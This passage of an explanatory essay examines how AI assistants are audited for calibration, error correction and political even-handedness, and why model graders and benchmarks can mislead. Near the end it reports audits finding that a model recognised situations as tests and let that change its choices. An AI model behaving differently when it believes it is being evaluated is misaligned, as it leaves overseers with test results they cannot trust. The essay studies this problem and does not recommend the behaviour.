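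An assistant can also answer and state how sure it is. It is well calibrated if the claims it calls 80% likely turn out true 80% of the time. Suppose it gives 100 claims a 90% chance of being true and another 100 a 60% chance, and later evidence confirms 72 of the first group and 61 of the second. Users can then trust its 60% estimates, but they should treat its 90% estimates as closer to 70%.

An assistant can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the posts people ask about are true, an assistant that gave every post a 50% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the true posts from the false ones. The test also needs claims that are eventually settled. A tester could record an assistant's estimates in the first days of a breaking story and score them months later, once there is enough evidence. Some questions, such as the origin of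 Covid-19, may never be settled.

### Error logs and the time to a fix

After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced bad summaries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes errors "continuously" as users flag them. These changes would not reach people who had read the earlier versions, and the public would not have known about them without NPR's article.

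Platforms left a poor record of their own mistakes. Meta's European report counted reversed demotions, but a total doesn't show which verdicts were wrong or how long each one stood. X was more open, because its public data records when each note's status changed. Outsiders can examine Grok's answers in more detail because its replies are public. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* introduces a dashboard of the posts that drew the most fact-checking requests, with Grok's median reply and any Community Notes. Outsiders can't build a similar dashboard for private chats.

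A developer could publish its log of corrections without revealing anyone's conversation by describing each question in general terms. If the log also included when the developer learned of each error, readers could calculate how long each fix took, which matters as much as the error rate. If 10,000 people a day ask a question and 30% get a wrong answer, 36,000 people are misinformed if the fix takes 12 days, compared with 6,000 if it takes two.

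The company would have to define a fix carefully, because answers vary by chance. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, has noted high levels of inconsistency in models' answers about public services (ODI). An assistant that is right 70% of the time will give three right answers in a row about a third of the time, so a tester who checked only three times could record a fix that never happened. The same assistant would give ten right answers in a row only about 3% of the time. Removing an answer, as Bing did, should count as an abstention, not a correction.

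The log should also record whether the fix works on questions the company hasn't seen. Full Fact publishes its questions and reference answers, which lets critics check its judgement but also lets a developer correct only those 22 answers. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some questions secret and rewording the published ones in the next round.

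## Testing whether the answers are even-handed

An assistant can get every fact right and still favour one side. It might write a lively speech for a tax cut and a dull one against it, or help one party's supporters write a leaflet and refuse to help the other's. A factual audit would miss both problems, because neither requires a false sentence. To find them, testers have to compare answers with each other or look at what a single answer leaves out.

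Since 2025, two developers and several outside groups have tested whether AI assistants' answers are even-handed, and their results look contradictory. Depending on the test, Grok is almost perfectly even-handed, leans left or leans right.

### Five faults in a single answer

OpenAI published its test in October 2025. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. On each topic, the wording ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative, with a neutral version in the middle. On parenthood, the neutral question was "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative one described young women as brainwashed into seeing children as a curse.

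OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model then graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The size of that improvement is hard to judge because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as a guide did not score zero. A 30% cut would lower GPT-4o's score from 0.107 to about 0.075. That would remove more than half of the avoidable bias if the reference answers scored 0.05, but about a third if they scored 0.01.

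The score measures how biased an answer is, but not in which direction. An assistant that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could get the same score as one that flattered only liberals. The results for different wordings are better evidence of direction. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. The models rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user, and more often presented opinions as their own, covered only one side, or amplified the user's slant.

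OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. But most requests to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of the responses were political, the share of those that showed signs of bias could be as high as 1%.

The test left out web search, so it couldn't detect answers that rely on slanted sources, such as the partisan sites in NewsGuard's midterm audit.

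### Matched requests from opposing sides

A month later, Anthropic published a test that compares two answers instead of judging one. The tester sends a model two requests on the same subject from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence.

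Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results. It counted a pair as even-handed if both answers were similarly helpful and detailed, with similarly strong evidence. A pair with three full paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. It separately recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model being tested refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
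|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini scored highest for even-handedness but was one of the two models least likely to mention opposing views. This is possible because two equally one-sided essays make a perfectly even-handed pair. If both users wanted a persuasive essay, one-sided essays are also the most helpful response.

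The comparison was uneven because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their usual system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt includes instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic found that these prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5 might have done better with suitable instructions, although Gemini came first without any.

Anthropic has reported on political bias in the system card for each model it has released since February 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, rates the model as comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on bias and integrity. That suggests Claude has not become less even-handed, but it doesn't update the November 2025 comparison with other companies' models, which have also changed since then.

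### Slant as readers see it

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had the public grade the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). More than 10,000 Americans compared the answers with one another, without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts 180,126 judgements, about 18 per person.

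On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, the least slanted. Musk's xAI ranked second for perceived slant, although it advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven companies. Democrats had little reason to complain of answers that favoured their own side, so the finding is hard to dismiss as partisan resentment.

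One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model's answer favored abolition on the grounds that an execution allows no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or possible deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, its answer acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both sides. People generally found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and the instruction reduced perceived bias most among Republicans.

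Readers' perceptions are a good measure for a value question like this one, which has no correct answer to compare the responses with. They are a poor measure when the evidence favours one side, because people who reject the evidence will think an accurate answer is slanted. Hall acknowledges that an answer may seem neutral but be wrong, or be correct without seeming neutral. He suspects that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" could strike people as biased, and planned to test questions with clear facts.

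### One side or both

In June 2026 The Washington Post examined whether chatbots presented one side or both when asked about controversial subjects. Hindi (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini usually gave both sides. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%.

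Grok leaned left on many topics but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched Musk's public views. The Decoder suggests that somebody deliberately intervened on that subject. That is plausible because xAI rewrote Grok's political instructions in 2025, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the position came from a deliberate change or from training.

One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. International law forbids wars of conquest, and an assistant that leaves this out to keep the two sides equal would mislead the user. Yet an answer that makes the case for conquest is better balanced than one that doesn't if balance is measured only by counting sides.

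Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write about 107 policy proposals, most of them from online guides that match voters with parties (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media captions. Each combination had three versions, which called the proposal a good idea, called it a bad idea or did neither, for a total of 24,717 prompts per model.

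Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 146,350 usable texts on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", and counted refusals separately. When the prompt did not call the proposal good or bad, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. At least half of Grok's texts were entirely supportive on 50 proposals, and at least half of DeepSeek's were on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal.

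The prompts probably contributed to this. One of the supposedly neutral ones was for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is a request for the case in favour.

Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), its texts averaged +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. Grok supported proposals more readily in general, but that can't fully explain its answers. It could have raised Grok's score on this restrictive migration policy even without a conservative leaning, but Grok averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83.

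The researchers also compared the models' positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

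Part of this result comes from the scoring method. A balanced text counts as 0, while each party's position on a proposal is −2, −1, +1 or +2. An assistant that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever those positions were. GPT, which wrote the most balanced texts, was almost exactly as close to the Center Party as to the Social Democrats.

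Danish researchers instead used questionnaires, asking several models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Bruinsma and colleagues avoided questionnaires because voters usually want an assistant to do something for them and rarely ask for its position. But the Danish method is closer to what happens when a voter does ask for its position.

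### Why the results disagree

An assistant might always argue for abolition when asked whether to abolish the death penalty, but write equally good essays for either side on request. It would do well on Anthropic's paired essays. OpenAI's grader would mark it down for covering only one side, and a count like the Post's would record a left-leaning answer. All three results would be right because they describe different behaviour.

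The same thing seems to have happened with Grok.

| Test | What the model received | What counted as fair | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Dartmouth, in Harrison | 30 political questions | Readers see no slant | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Anthropic | Paired requests from opposing sides | Two equally good answers | 96%, second of six models |
| Washington Post, in The Decoder | Questions on controversial subjects | Both sides in one answer | Left-leaning on many topics, right-leaning on trans rights |
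| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing tasks on Swedish proposals | Balanced text, by a model's grading | More conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender |

Grok changed between these tests. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers published their results in May 2025, before xAI's changes that July, and the Swedish team used Grok 4.3 more than a year later. The political scale also differs by country, so an assistant that supports high taxes and generous welfare would seem further left in the United States than in Sweden.

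This variety lets a developer publicize whichever test makes its model look best. The US government's guidance sets no passing score, so two vendors could both report good results that nobody can compare. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that until better tools exist, technology executives will in effect decide their models' ideological direction.

Users also can't learn much from these tests about long conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swedish team judged answers to individual prompts, but in everyday use an assistant may already have earlier messages that reveal which side the user is on. Bruinsma told Chalmers that the team wants to study this next, along with how the answers affect people's votes.

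### Models grading models

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swedish researchers all used language models as graders because there were too many answers for people to read. But a company's model may miss biases that it shares with the answers it grades. If Claude tends to add a caveat to conservative arguments but not to liberal ones, it may miss the difference when it grades them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained more broadly in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's system card was "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision.

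Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, its grades matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and those of Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored Google's and xAI's models slightly above Anthropic's own, which is evidence against crude favouritism.

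The graders' 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs are easy to pass. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. The real graders did better, but they disagreed on 8% of pairs, equivalent to 108 of the full 1,350. Gemini's 97% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% differ by only about 40 pairs, so the order of the top four models means little.

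When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, its grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex or one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude's judgement seems closer to what most people mean by even-handedness, but both graders had the same instructions, so written criteria do not guarantee that graders will apply the same standard.

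Even-handedness scores may also depend on which company made the grader. The two Claude graders' scores for the six models had a correlation above 0.99, while the correlation between Claude's scores and GPT-5's was 0.86. Anthropic had to extract GPT-5's verdicts in a different way, which may explain some of that gap.

Cross-checks can show whether a second model would apply the instructions the same way, but not whether the instructions are fair. OpenAI's validation has the same weakness, because OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers written to illustrate its own idea of objectivity.

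People from opposing political camps could provide a more independent check. Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly, and that AI can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately. He suggests surveying small groups periodically and training models on their responses. Even a few hundred human judgements would help. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 answers for two people to code, but the coding isn't finished. If the coders agree with the Gemini grader on 90% of those answers, the margin of error on that rate will be about 2.5 percentage points.

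Better graders won't help if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found, in 43% of transcripts, internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. Those were not political tests, and a model may not recognize a request for an essay on taxes as a test. Testers can make recognition less likely by adapting tasks from real users' requests, as the Swedish team did.

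### When the evidence is lopsided

Even a flawless grader would penalize accurate answers if its instructions required the two sides to be treated equally when the evidence is unequal. Anthropic's criteria for an even-handed pair of answers include similar strength of evidence. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and in 80 of them the two sides have comparable evidence or disagree about values. In the other 20, the evidence clearly favours one side, as when one user asks for research showing that childhood vaccines cause autism and another asks for research showing that they don't.

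Assistant A treats both sides equally well in the 80 comparable pairs and reports the evidence accurately in the 20 lopsided ones. Assistant B favours one side in 10 of the comparable pairs. In the lopsided pairs, it exaggerates the weaker evidence until the two answers look equally strong. A strict grader would score them as follows.

| | Comparable pairs passed | Lopsided pairs passed | Total score |
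|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Assistant B | 70 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 90% |

Assistant B scores higher although it is worse on both kinds of pair. To reach 95% with this grader, an assistant would have to make unequal evidence look equal in at least 15 of the 20 lopsided pairs.

Anthropic's test is probably less distorted than this. It used politically contentious topics, and many of its tasks were essays or stories, in which a writer can make a good case for either side without misstating the evidence. A sensible grader may also allow for differences that reflect the facts. The risk of distortion is greatest in tasks about what research supports a claim. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate as well as even-handed, but none of the test's three measures covers accuracy.

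According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, some studies have found that models focused on factual accuracy can appear politically biased when the facts on a contested issue support one side. A test that counts how many sides an answer supports has the same problem, because an accurate answer about vaccines and autism supports only one.

OpenAI's criteria are better in this respect. They penalize one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so an assistant can say plainly that vaccines don't cause autism. But the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate every time it scores an answer.

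### Separate scores for settled, open and value questions

Testers could make that decision before grading begins, by sorting the questions and scoring each kind differently.

| Kind of question | What to score | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Whether the answer is accurate and equally plain whoever asks | Softening a fact for users who dislike it |
| Open | Whether both sides get the same account of the evidence and its gaps | Sounding more certain when the user favours one theory |
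| Value | Whether each side's case is equally good, in the view of people who hold it | Writing one side a better essay |

Under this system, Assistant A would score 100% on both kinds of pair. Assistant B would score 88% on the comparable pairs and zero on the lopsided ones. People from opposing camps could grade the value questions, where it matters least if they agree on something false.

Testers would have to split mixed questions first, such as those about the death penalty, and score each part by its own standard.

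An assistant can also show bias on settled questions by treating one side's mistakes more gently. To detect this, a test should include facts that are awkward for each side. For example, the 2020 US presidential election was not stolen, and nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal does. An assistant that states one of these facts plainly and hedges the other has a double standard, even if neither answer contains an error. An assistant that applies the same standard to both sides may still correct one side more often in everyday use.

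The main objection to separate scores is that whoever sorts the questions into settled and disputed can influence the result. A developer could excuse a one-sided answer by calling the question settled. Even a well-meaning sorter can make a mistake, as Facebook did when it treated the origin of Covid-19 as settled.

The objection is serious, but a single combined score doesn't avoid it. A test that demands equally strong evidence for both sides of every pair in effect treats every question as unsettled, and OpenAI's approach leaves the sorting to a model. Hall accepts that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and advises companies to consider which values they regard as non-negotiable. If testers publish how they sorted the questions, critics can at least challenge particular choices.

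Testers can also report how much the result depends on the disputed cases. Suppose sorters from different political camps agree that 60 pairs concern values, and an assistant treats 57 of them evenly, for a score of 95%. The sorters can't agree on another 12 pairs, and the assistant gave one-sided answers in 10 of those. If the 12 count as value questions, its score falls to 59 out of 72, or 82%. Given both figures, readers can look up the 12 pairs and decide whether to count them. The sorters should finish before anyone sees the answers, because otherwise a company could reclassify the questions its model had failed.
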